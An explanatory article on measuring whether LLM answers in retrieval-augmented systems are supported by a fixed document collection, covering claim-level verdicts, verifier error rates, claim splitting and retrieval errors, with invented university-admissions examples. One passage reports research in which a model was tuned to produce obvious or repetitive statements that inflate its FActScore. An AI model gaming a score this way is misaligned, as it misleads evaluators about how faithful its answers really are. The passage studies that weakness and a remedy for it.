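# Measuring whether an LLM's answers are supported by a fixed set of documents

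## What it means for an answer to be supported by a fixed set of documents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training. When someone asks it about a particular university, company or court ruling, it may give an outdated fact, a fact about a different institution or a plausible invention. Many organisations therefore require the model to base every answer on a fixed set of texts, called a document collection. Measuring whether the answers meet this requirement takes a definition of support precise enough for two people to apply it the same way, and a method for checking whether a score measures support as defined.

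### From a question to an answer

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes as a two-step process. First, the software retrieves passages from the collection that seem relevant to the question, by matching keywords or comparing numerical representations of meaning. It then gives these passages to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer.

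University admissions are a typical use. Deadlines, prerequisites and eligibility rules differ between institutions, and a model working from memory may confuse two universities. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for retrieval. *Marcel* (2025) describes a deployed chatbot that answers enrolment questions from a university's own resources. The advising chatbot in *hoBIT* (2026) draws on 515 sources: 3 PDFs of regulations and orientation material, 89 department webpages, 137 notices and 286 FAQ entries. The chatbot in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) typically retrieves ten to twenty passages per question and ranks official sources above community posts. It has a standing instruction to avoid speculation and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence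 is insufficient.

Lawyers use similar tools over case law and statutes, and companies use them over their own policies. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so it has to come from the current policy document, regardless of what the model may have learned elsewhere.

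A model that retrieves documents can still give answers they don't support. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as avoiding invented material. The tools made a false statement, or wrongly cited a source as support, between 17% and 33% of the time. These rates are for products of early 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. In another test, LexisNexis's tool was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. Search and generation each contributed an error to that answer, and the link to a genuine document made it look sound.

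### Claims and the three verdicts

One answer can contain both supported and unsupported statements, so it is natural to check each claim separately. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check by itself. Yu and colleagues require a claim to be self-contained, with no pronouns that refer to something outside it, and to keep the answer's negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", since dropping any of these can change the claim's meaning.

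Each claim in an answer is supported if the documents state it or it follows directly from them, contradicted if they rule it out, and baseless if they neither support it nor rule it out. Contradicted and baseless claims are both unsupported. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy under which a free trial lasts 14 days, only new users are eligible and everyone must verify their identity first. In their example answer, the claim that the trial lasts 14 days is supported, the claim that users need no verification is contradicted, and the claim that the trial includes priority email support is baseless. The claim that verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days is also supported, because three sentences of the policy together contain all of that information, although no single sentence does.

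An answer is faithful when the documents support every claim in it. Authors use different labels. Yu and colleagues write "entailed" for supported. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of answers to requests about a supplied document in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They tried out prompts in which "unsupported" means only baseless, and a fourth label covers sentences that need no support, such as greetings, opinions and questions.

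The difference between contradicted and baseless claims does not affect a plain pass or fail, but it matters a good deal to whoever checks the verdict. A reviewer can confirm a contradiction by looking up the conflicting passage, whereas confirming that a claim is baseless means establishing that nothing in the text supports it. A verdict of "baseless" therefore applies only to the text that someone searched.

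### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support, a property it calls "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Let *P* be some parts of a document collection, and let *s* be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time *t* is fixed. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer will affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* relative to *t*.

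Their example is a paragraph stating that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

Real answers rarely consist of standalone propositions. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone fills in who and when, so Rashkin and colleagues first replace each sentence with its explicature, a paraphrase that has the same meaning without the surrounding conversation. Their full definition sets four conditions. The system must supply the source passages along with the sentence; the sentence must be interpretable in its context; its explicature must be a standalone proposition, which excludes questions;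 and the explicature must pass the "according to" test. Support also depends on the time *t*. "The deadline is in three weeks" may be supported on Monday and contradicted a month later, even though neither the sentence nor the document has changed.

The definition permits reasoning over several passages, including arithmetic, but sets no precise limit on it. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but accepting the claim also requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this case among the difficult ones. Their instructions lean towards strictness. Annotators must assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and must not count a statement as supported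 if it is misleadingly worded, lacks important context or changes even a slight detail. One prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested is at least as strict, and bars world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial".

Support is a judgment that readers make under a stated rule, and the rule can be more or less strict. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each item and found moderate to high agreement, which shows that the test is workable. But two teams can both report "support" and get different numbers because one accepts a borderline case that the other rejects. Anyone building a measurement should write down the rule, with borderline cases, before labelling anything.

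### An invented example

The following case is invented. A university's collection contains three relevant statements:

- D1: "Most programmes require IELTS 6.5" (IELTS is a test of English).
- D2: "Applicants with an average of 65% or higher are normally considered."
- D3: "The application fee is £60 and is not refundable."

An applicant with a 70% average asks about the entry requirements and the fee. The system answers: "You need 6.5 in IELTS. Your 70% average is above the normal threshold. The fee is £60, and it is refunded if you withdraw within 14 days. Decisions take about six weeks." The answer contains five claims in four sentences.

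| | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You need 6.5 in IELTS. | Unsupported: stronger than the source | D1 covers most programmes; the claim makes no exception |
| 2 | Your 70% average is above the normal threshold. | Supported by inference | 70 is more than the 65 in D2 |
| 3 | The fee is £60. | Supported | D3 states it |
| 4 | The fee is refunded if you withdraw within 14 days. | Contradicted | D3 rules out refunds |
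| 5 | Decisions take about six weeks. | Baseless | Nothing in D1 to D3 bears on it |

Claim 1 is harder to classify. It is almost identical to D1 but omits the word "most". D1 does not specify what the remaining programmes require, so the claim is baseless where it goes beyond D1. A reader who takes "most" to imply "not all" might call the claim contradicted, but it is unsupported on either reading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of overstatement as one of scope, because the claim covers more situations than its evidence does.

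The 70% figure in Claim 2 comes from the applicant, not from any document. Jacovi and colleagues allow a response to rest on the user's request as well as the documents. Otherwise, an answer that applied a rule to facts the user supplied could not count as supported. Claim 2 also keeps the hedge in D2 by referring to the "normal" threshold. "Your 70% average guarantees that we will consider you" would not be supported, because it drops that hedge.

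### Support, truth, correctness and completeness

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is supported with whether it is true in the world, correct as an answer to the question, or complete, meaning that it covers every part of what the applicant asked. The cases below are also invented and use the same three documents.

| Question and answer | Supported | True | Correct as an answer | Complete |
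|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long do decisions take?" "About six weeks." The office does take six weeks, but no document gives the figure. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "What is the fee?" "£60." The university has since raised it to £75, and D3 is out of date. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Is my 70% average high enough?" "The application fee is £60." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "What are the entry requirements?" "Applicants with an average of 65% or higher are normally considered." | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | No: IELTS is missing |

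The first row is a common failure in practice. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) reports a pattern it calls over-specification. When asked what a student needs in order to study in a particular country, a model lists the documents named in the references and then adds others that sound just as likely. Some of the additions may be true, but they are still unfaithful because a reader cannot use the references to tell the true additions from the false ones.

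The second row also has a real example. Magesh and colleagues show an answer from LexisNexis's tool that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, which had not been overruled and which described the *Casey* standard. The cited text may well support the answer under the "according to" test. But the answer is false as a statement of current law, and Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination. They use "grounded" in a lawyer's sense, which requires a response to rest on law that governs the question, and they note that computer scientists use the word more narrowly.

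The narrower notion of support, which checks an answer only against the documents, seems the better one to score, provided that someone else is responsible for the documents. The lawyer's sense is closer to what a client needs, but Yu and colleagues argue that if the retrieved documents are the sole authority, anyone can verify every claim by reading them, which makes the system auditable. Checking whether a claim is true could require reading beyond any fixed set. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. If the collection is outdated, a high score shows only that the system reliably passes on outdated rules. Choosing which text to check against is a separate measurement problem.

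A model whose answers are better supported by documents than another model's can still be less accurate when answering from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models both on keeping to a supplied document and on answering factual questions from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the documents and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the documents and 57.1% from memory. The two tests use different questions and judges, so one model's two scores are not strictly comparable with each other. But a single ability behind both scores would not easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than o3 on one test and worse on the other.

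As for the third and fourth rows, an evasive answer is about the easiest way to be faithful. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, based on a detailed report, and is told that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. This response is fully supported but tells the reader almost nothing useful. Some evaluations combine several properties into one measure. For example, "Grounded Correctness" in *hoBIT* requires an answer to be both correct and based on appropriate sources. This gives a convenient headline figure, but a drop in it doesn't by itself show whether the answers became incorrect or stopped being based on appropriate sources.

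### Whether a score measures support

A faithfulness score is a number meant to measure faithfulness, often the share of claims judged supported. The claims are usually judged by a verifier, which is any model that decides whether a text supports a claim. A verifier made by prompting a general-purpose LLM is called an LLM judge. A faithfulness score may not measure faithfulness, and since the 1950s psychologists have studied this kind of gap between a score and what it is meant to measure.

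In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as an attribute that testers postulate and expect to show up in test performance. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because the scores might instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. Such evidence could include a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl argue that this kind of investigation is necessary whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

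A faithfulness score may agree with human labels because it measures support, or because supported claims in the labeled dataset happen to share more words with their sources. The labels can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues re-annotated a widely used benchmark and found many unsupported statements that the original annotators had missed.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick restates a definition from 1989, under which validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and acted on, not of the test itself. A metric that works for news summaries may therefore be invalid for admissions rules. Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow. For example, a faithfulness score that checked only numbers and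 dates would pass claim 1 in the admissions example. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the property affects the score, as when a verifier marks an answer down for paraphrasing. Jacobs and Wallach, who brought these ideas into the study of computational systems, stress in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that construct validity is always a matter of degree.

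Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much, so the fault probably lay in the measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A simple model shows why the two need different remedies. Let *f* be the true share of supported claims in a set of answers, and let the *n*th run of a judge over that set return

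*m*ₙ = *f* + *b* + *e*ₙ

where *e*ₙ is random error that averages to zero and *b* is a systematic error common to all runs. The average over many runs approaches *f* + *b*. Repetition removes the random part and leaves *b* exactly where it was.

A judge can be very consistent but useless if it always gives the same verdict. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They ask for both invariance, meaning that the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves support unchanged, and sensitivity to edits, meaning that the verdict changes when an edit changes support.

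### True positive rate, true negative rate and balanced accuracy

Given a set of claims with trusted labels, one can count a verifier's errors directly. With "supported" as the positive class, the definitions are:

- True positive rate (TPR) = supported claims that the verifier accepts ÷ all supported claims
- True negative rate (TNR) = unsupported claims that the verifier flags ÷ all unsupported claims
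- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

Suppose a verifier reads the admissions answer, flags the refund claim and accepts the rest. It accepts both supported claims, so its TPR is 2/2, or 100%. It flags one of the three unsupported claims, so its TNR is 1/3, or 33%. Its balanced accuracy is 67%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when most items are supported, as they usually are. Jacovi and colleagues tried several judge prompts on a test set in which grounded responses outnumbered the others by 87 to 13. One prompt, which asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a single verdict on each whole response, was right 82.0% of the time. But its error rates imply a TPR of 95.9% and a TNR of 4.8%, which means it missed nearly every ungrounded response. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 50.4%, about what a verifier would get by accepting everything. Another prompt, which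 had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine responses span by span, was right less often, 77.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 78.3%, with a TPR of 77.6% and a TNR of 79.0%.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error a verifier makes more often. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared verifiers on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions. GPT-4-turbo had a TPR of 68% and a TNR of 53%; a smaller specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly swapped. At these rates, GPT-4-turbo in an admissions office would let about half of the unsupported claims through to applicants, while the smaller model would send staff to re-check many supported ones. Since the two errors are seldom equally harmful, Godbole and Jia recommend reporting both rates.

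## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The admissions answer has four sentences but five claims, because one sentence contains both the correct fee and a made-up refund. A verifier that checks the sentence as a whole has to give both claims the same verdict. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a tool for splitting claims, explains that when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part statement, the verifier may accept all of it and overlook the part that the evidence contradicts. Splitting lets the verifier judge the refund separately, but it also adds a source of error, since the score then depends on what the software counts as a claim.

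### The procedure

An LLM usually does the splitting, following written instructions and a few worked examples. It first extracts each factual statement as a short sentence. The fee sentence becomes "The fee is £60" and "It is refunded if you withdraw within 14 days". The condition has to stay with the refund, because "The fee is refunded" is a broader claim. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists the loss of details and of logical relationships, such as causes and contrasts, among the errors that make a verifier's final verdict wrong.

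The model then rewrites each statement so that it stands alone. "It is refunded" becomes "The application fee is refunded", and a relative date such as "next month" becomes an actual date. If the rewrite adds too little detail, a document about a different person with the same name may seem to support the claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986, where the rewrite should specify that she is the Swedish footballer.

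A rewrite can also add too much. If it includes Jansson's date of birth and club, a document has to confirm those details as well, and few will. Among the rewrites that make the meaning clear, Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend choosing the one that the most documents would fully support. In the admissions example, "The £60 application fee is refunded if you withdraw within 14 days" adds too much, because an error in the amount would count against both the fee claim and the refund claim.

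To measure how often rewriting adds too much to a claim, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had an LLM write articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. They then looked for rewritten claims that were unsupported only because the rewrite had added the missing fact. An automatic check flagged 13.4% of claims under a simple rewriting prompt and 3.9% under a more restrictive one. On inspection, 72.5% and 43.8% of the flagged rewrites, respectively, had added too much, or about 10% and 2% of all claims.

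Finally, the model drops greetings and other sentences that need no support. It also removes duplicates, which are common in long answers that state a point in the introduction and repeat it in the summary.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, do most of this in one model call per sentence. The model is given the sentence, the user's question and two sentences on either side. It decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, rewrites that part so it makes sense on its own, and lists the relationships the claims must preserve, such as negation, comparison and time. It then writes out the claims. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence refers to, the model must report this instead of guessing.

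### From FActScore to current tools

The method became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to check biographies written by LLMs. FActScore divides a text into sentences and asks an LLM to break each one into independent facts, with eight worked examples in the prompt (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*). The score is the percentage of these facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

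RAGAS, also from 2023, applies the same idea to RAG, with the retrieved passages as the source. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reimplements it for the programming language R. An LLM reduces each answer to simplified factual statements and then checks them one at a time. In the validation study, the LLM extracted 383 statements from 90 answers, and two people and the software judged the same statements. The people labelled only what the LLM had extracted, so their labels can't show whether it left out any claims.

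*RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extracts claims from both the system's answer and a reference answer, using Llama 3 70B to extract and check them. It computes a faithfulness score from the system's claims. It uses the reference claims to identify what the system should have included but didn't, which the faithfulness score doesn't measure.

Newer tools mostly try to correct the faults of working one sentence at a time. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, examined the claims that SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore, extracted from one 19-sentence answer. They judged 39 of the 57 claims faulty. Some were opinions, tautologies or too ambiguous to check, and others repeated earlier claims. SAFE also missed claims that could only be drawn from several sentences together. FaStfact instead has the model extract finished claims in one call from a chunk of several sentences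 or the whole answer. When annotators corrected its output, they left an average of 14.8 claims per answer unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2.

To save searches, FaStfact has the model that extracts the claims also judge each one from its own knowledge, and skips the search for evidence when the model is confident enough. This is unsuitable for a fixed document collection. In an admissions office, for example, the claim "Decisions take about six weeks" could be marked as supported although no document mentions it. Anyone using FaStfact for this purpose should switch that step off.

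Splitting errors can be rare. *VetScore* (2026), a scoring method for veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven segments had faults. Five of these were slight changes of meaning, and none were invented or omitted claims. Correcting the faults changed the scores of those eleven segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. The effect on the overall average was small, but a slight change of meaning can still matter for an individual answer.

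### How the split changes the score

Depending on what counts as an item, the admissions answer has at least three possible scores:

| Items counted | Supported | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Claims | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Claims, plus "there is an application fee" and "the fee is charged in pounds" | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |

When the answer is scored by sentence, the correct fee earns no credit because the same sentence includes an invented refund, and only the statement about the 70% average passes. Scoring by claim counts the fee as supported. The last row adds two trivial claims that follow from the fee, which brings the score to more than double the sentence score, although the answer still gives the applicant the same three unsupported claims.

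Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on 6,000 biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models. They changed the splitter and kept the texts and the verifier fixed. The splitters that prompt an LLM produced between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography, but the average FActScore varied only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The splitters that produced the fewest and the most claims both gave 33.0%. A method based on grammatical parsing gave 24.1%, partly because it produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

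The choice of splitter also affected which model scored higher. With FActScore's own splitter, GPT-4 scored 55.9% and ChatGPT 52.2%. With the parsing method, ChatGPT was slightly ahead, at 36.8% to 35.6%. Scores from different splitters are therefore not comparable, and a team that changes its splitter should rescore its old answers.

Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each extracted claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's splitter, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. Without the check, answers lose points for claims that only the splitter made. The check doesn't catch claims that the splitter missed, or trivial claims that follow from the sentence.

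Trivial claims are a more serious problem when developers use the score to train or select models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tuned a small Mistral model to write obvious statements about people. Its FActScore was 83.0%, compared with 54.0% for the same model's ordinary biographies. A version tuned to repeat easy facts scored 78.0%.

Their remedy selects a subset of the claims before verification. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the software keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *w*ᵢ be the claim's weight. The software chooses the values of *x* that

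maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* implies claim *j* or the reverse.

Another constraint limits how many of the kept claims can be ones that don't follow from the original text. Each claim's weight is −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the claim is true given only bland statements such as "this is a person". An obvious claim has a *p* near 1, so its weight is near zero.

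In the admissions example, "The fee is £60" implies that the fee is in pounds, which implies that there is a fee. The software can keep only one of these three claims, so it keeps the amount, which is the most informative, and the score returns to 2/5. In the experiment, selecting claims this way reduced the score for obvious text from 83.0% to 36.2% and for repetitive text from 78.0% to 21.9%. The score for ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%.

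Removing implied claims seems safe for a fixed collection too. Weighting claims by how surprising they are needs more care, because an applicant may have asked about an unsurprising rule.

### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting a claim into parts may barely improve a verifier's accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared verdicts on whole claims with verdicts on their parts, counting a claim as supported only if every part was. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and smaller specialised verifiers had mixed results. Since splitting raised the cost two to four times, the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy. The claims tested were already short, typically with two to four facts each, so the result is little evidence about checking a long answer whole.

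Hu and colleagues found that the effect of splitting depends on the verifier and the length of the text. On single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. When they put the preceding sentences in front of each claim, the stronger verifier's accuracy without splitting fell to 55.5%, and splitting raised it by up to one percentage point. This comparison is weak evidence because they kept the original labels without checking whether the added sentences were supported.

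They explain the pattern with a simple model:

accuracy without splitting = *A*(*k*₀) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(*k*₁) × (1 − *E*)

Here *A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, *k*₀ is the complexity of the original text and *k*₁ that of its parts. The error from searching for evidence once is *e*, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and from searching separately for every part. With invented error rates of *e* = 5% and *E* = 15%, splitting raises the overall accuracy of a weak verifier that is right on 70% of whole texts and 85% of parts from 66.5% to 72.3%. For a strong verifier that is right on 90% of whole texts and 93% of parts, overall accuracy falls from 85.5% to 79.1%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two errors separately, so the model explains their results but can't predict whether a particular system will benefit from splitting.

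Hu and colleagues also combined as many as nine single-sentence claims into one text and told GPT-4o to split it into a set number of parts. They report F1, which combines the share of accepted items that are supported with the share of supported items that the verifier accepts. For single claims, F1 fell from 0.94 when the claim was left whole to 0.85 when it was split into nine parts. For texts of nine claims, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. They suggest splitting a complex text into fewer claims than it has sentences. In the admissions answer, that would leave the fee and the refund in one claim, which is the problem splitting is meant to solve.

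Checking every claim against the same retrieved passages avoids the errors that repeated searches can add, but it may also remove much of the benefit of splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When each part instead came with the evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes/no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and the model's reasoning drifted towards them.

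One response is to train the splitter to suit its verifier. Magomere and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the splits of a model fifty times larger. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several splits of the same text and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each split was scored on correct formatting, quality as graded by an LLM, and whether it helped the verifier reach the right verdict. They tested the trained splitter in six settings, four with biography excerpts and two with whole chatbot answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported classes.

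| Splitter | Model | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92 | 65.51% |
| DyDecomp, trained by reinforcement learning | Llama 3 70B | 1.66 | 65.91% |
| VeriScore prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| New prompt, no training | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.75 | 69.17% |
| New prompt, no training | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.20 | 71.30% |
| New prompt, with training | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.14 | 71.75% |

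VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) introduces DyDecomp, which trains a model to decide when to split, without changing the splitter itself.

The trained splitter has the best average, but training did not help on every kind of text. Compared with the same 8B model and prompt without training, it raised macro-F1 by about 4.4 points on the biographies, which came from the same dataset as the reinforcement learning examples. It lowered macro-F1 by about one point on the whole chatbot answers, which are closer to what a RAG system produces. For a new document collection, a good prompt on a larger model seems a reasonable starting point, since it scored less than half a point below the trained splitter.

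The gap to DyDecomp is also hard to interpret because Magomere and colleagues ran it with a different verifier. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts claim splitting to medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing splitters under the same verification methods. Still, DyDecomp's results show that errors can get through when long answers stay nearly whole. On answers from Bing Chat, it had a true positive rate of 93.7% and a true negative rate of 8.0%, so it accepted almost every answer that contained an error.

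Splitting shows where the error is, which is the better reply to the objection in *MiniCheck*. A reviewer who sees the whole admissions answer marked "unsupported" has to reread all of it, but one who sees the refund claim marked knows which sentence to correct and which rule to look up. This makes splitting worthwhile even if overall accuracy stays the same. A team that needs only a pass or fail for short answers should test a verifier on whole answers first, and split only if the verifier's true negative rate is too low.

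### Rules to write down before splitting

Some statements can reasonably be counted in more than one way, so the extraction prompt and the instructions for human annotators should use the same wording for how to count them.

Advice is the easiest content to mishandle because it can contain facts. Wan and colleagues class advice, instructions, predictions and hypotheticals as unverifiable, which suits encyclopaedic text. But the instruction "Send your transcript by 15 January" contains a deadline, and if the splitter drops it, an invented deadline goes unchecked. It is better to extract "The deadline for transcripts is 15 January" and drop only what has no factual content, such as "Apply early to avoid stress". Conditional statements should stay too, since most admissions rules have the form "if you do this, that follows".

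A hedge stays inside the claim it qualifies, so "Applicants with 65% are normally considered" is one claim.

It is hard to decide how many claims to count when an answer involves arithmetic. "Two applications cost £120" is one claim. The steps of the calculation should count as separate claims only if the answer states them. Counting unstated steps would let a splitter raise the score by writing out easy ones.

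Facts taken from the question can raise or lower the score. A splitter may extract the extra claim "The applicant has a 70% average" from "Your 70% average is above the normal threshold". If the verifier is given only the documents, the extra claim is baseless and the score falls from 2/5 to 2/6, or 0.33. If it is also given the question, the claim is supported and the score rises to 3/6, or 0.50. The simplest rule is to count a fact from the question only if the answer changes it. An answer that told this applicant "your 75% average is above the threshold" would then have an unsupported claim, even though 75% is also above the 65% threshold.

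## Choosing the text each claim is checked against

The same claim can be supported or baseless depending on what the verifier reads. Suppose the admissions collection also contains D4: "Decisions take about six weeks." If the search step retrieves D1 to D3 but misses D4, the claim about six weeks is baseless against the retrieved passages, although the collection supports it. An evaluator can check claims against any of four texts, and will find different errors with each.

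| Text | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage the answer cites | Citations that don't support their sentence; sentences without a citation | A wrong or outdated source; anything the answer leaves out | One check per citation, but the system has to cite |
| All retrieved passages | Claims that the model added to the text it received | A wrong or outdated document among the passages; a citation to the wrong passage | A few passages per claim and no human labels |
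| The whole collection | False statements that the documents are silent; conflicts between documents | Rules for another programme or year, if the claim doesn't name the one it is about | Up to thousands of passages per claim, or a second search |
| A reference answer written by a person | Answers built on the wrong document; omissions | Claims that match the reference but have no support in the documents | Expert time for every question |

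For routine scoring, the retrieved passages are a sensible default because they are the text the model was given. But the score then measures only the writing step, so evaluators need to check separately whether the search step found the right documents.

### When the search step retrieves the wrong document

An answer that accurately reports the wrong document gets a high score when checked against the retrieved passages. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) presents a system that screens emission incidents at two coke plants of a Dutch steel producer. For each incident, the software retrieves permit conditions and an LLM writes a report that cites the relevant ones. The conditions for both plants are in one collection and use much the same vocabulary.

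With a search that combined keywords and meaning, 58.1% of the 74 reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. Jurkevicius and Hsu reduced this to zero by labelling each condition by plant, adding a second ranking step and moving the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the ranking. Yet the RAGAS faithfulness score for the whole report rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. Scoring the same reports twice could change a RAGAS score by as much as 0.03, so nobody could have found the problem from that score.

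The plant labels revealed the error. Because the ranking and the check used the same labels, the result of zero shows only that the ranking worked as intended, not that the system chose the right conditions for each incident. Still, a similar check is easy wherever documents have a clear scope. An admissions office could label each document by programme and year of entry, then count the answers that rely on a document for the wrong programme or year.

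Checking against the whole collection would have missed the error, because the collection also contains the other plant's conditions. The claim has to name the plant. Either plant's permit could support "The limit is 10 mg", but if the claim is "The limit at plant 1 is 10 mg", only a text that covers plant 1 can support it.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in a system that answers questions about AI policy from 947 documents. Countries borrow each other's regulatory wording, so the search sometimes returned another country's rules, and the model attributed them to the country in the question. When a policy was too recent to be in the collection, the search returned related but older documents, and the model answered confidently from those. The two versions of the model scored 0.78 and 0.80 for faithfulness,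 while the accuracy of the complete systems ranged from 0.56 to 0.61. The gap is weak evidence by itself because the scores measure different things. The paper also gives examples of the failures without counting them.

Their results also show why the search step needs more than one measure. Training the search model on policy questions moved the first relevant passage higher in the results. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by that passage's position, rose from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.75. But the top 20 results contained only about 50% of all relevant passages, down from 59%, and answer accuracy with the original language model fell from 0.605 to 0.580.

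### Comparing retrieved documents with known correct ones

One way to separate search errors from writing errors is to run the same system twice, once with ordinary search and once with documents known to be correct. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) did this for Canadian case law in *CanLegalRAGBench*, using 532 synthetic questions based on real court decisions, with reference answers written by law students and a paralegal. The search covered all the documents in one condition and only those behind the reference answer in the other.

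An LLM then split each answer into claims and computed two scores. Groundedness is the share of claims that the supplied documents support. Accuracy is the share that the reference answer supports.

| Model | Groundedness, correct documents | Groundedness, ordinary search | Accuracy, correct documents | Accuracy, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
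| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.8% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

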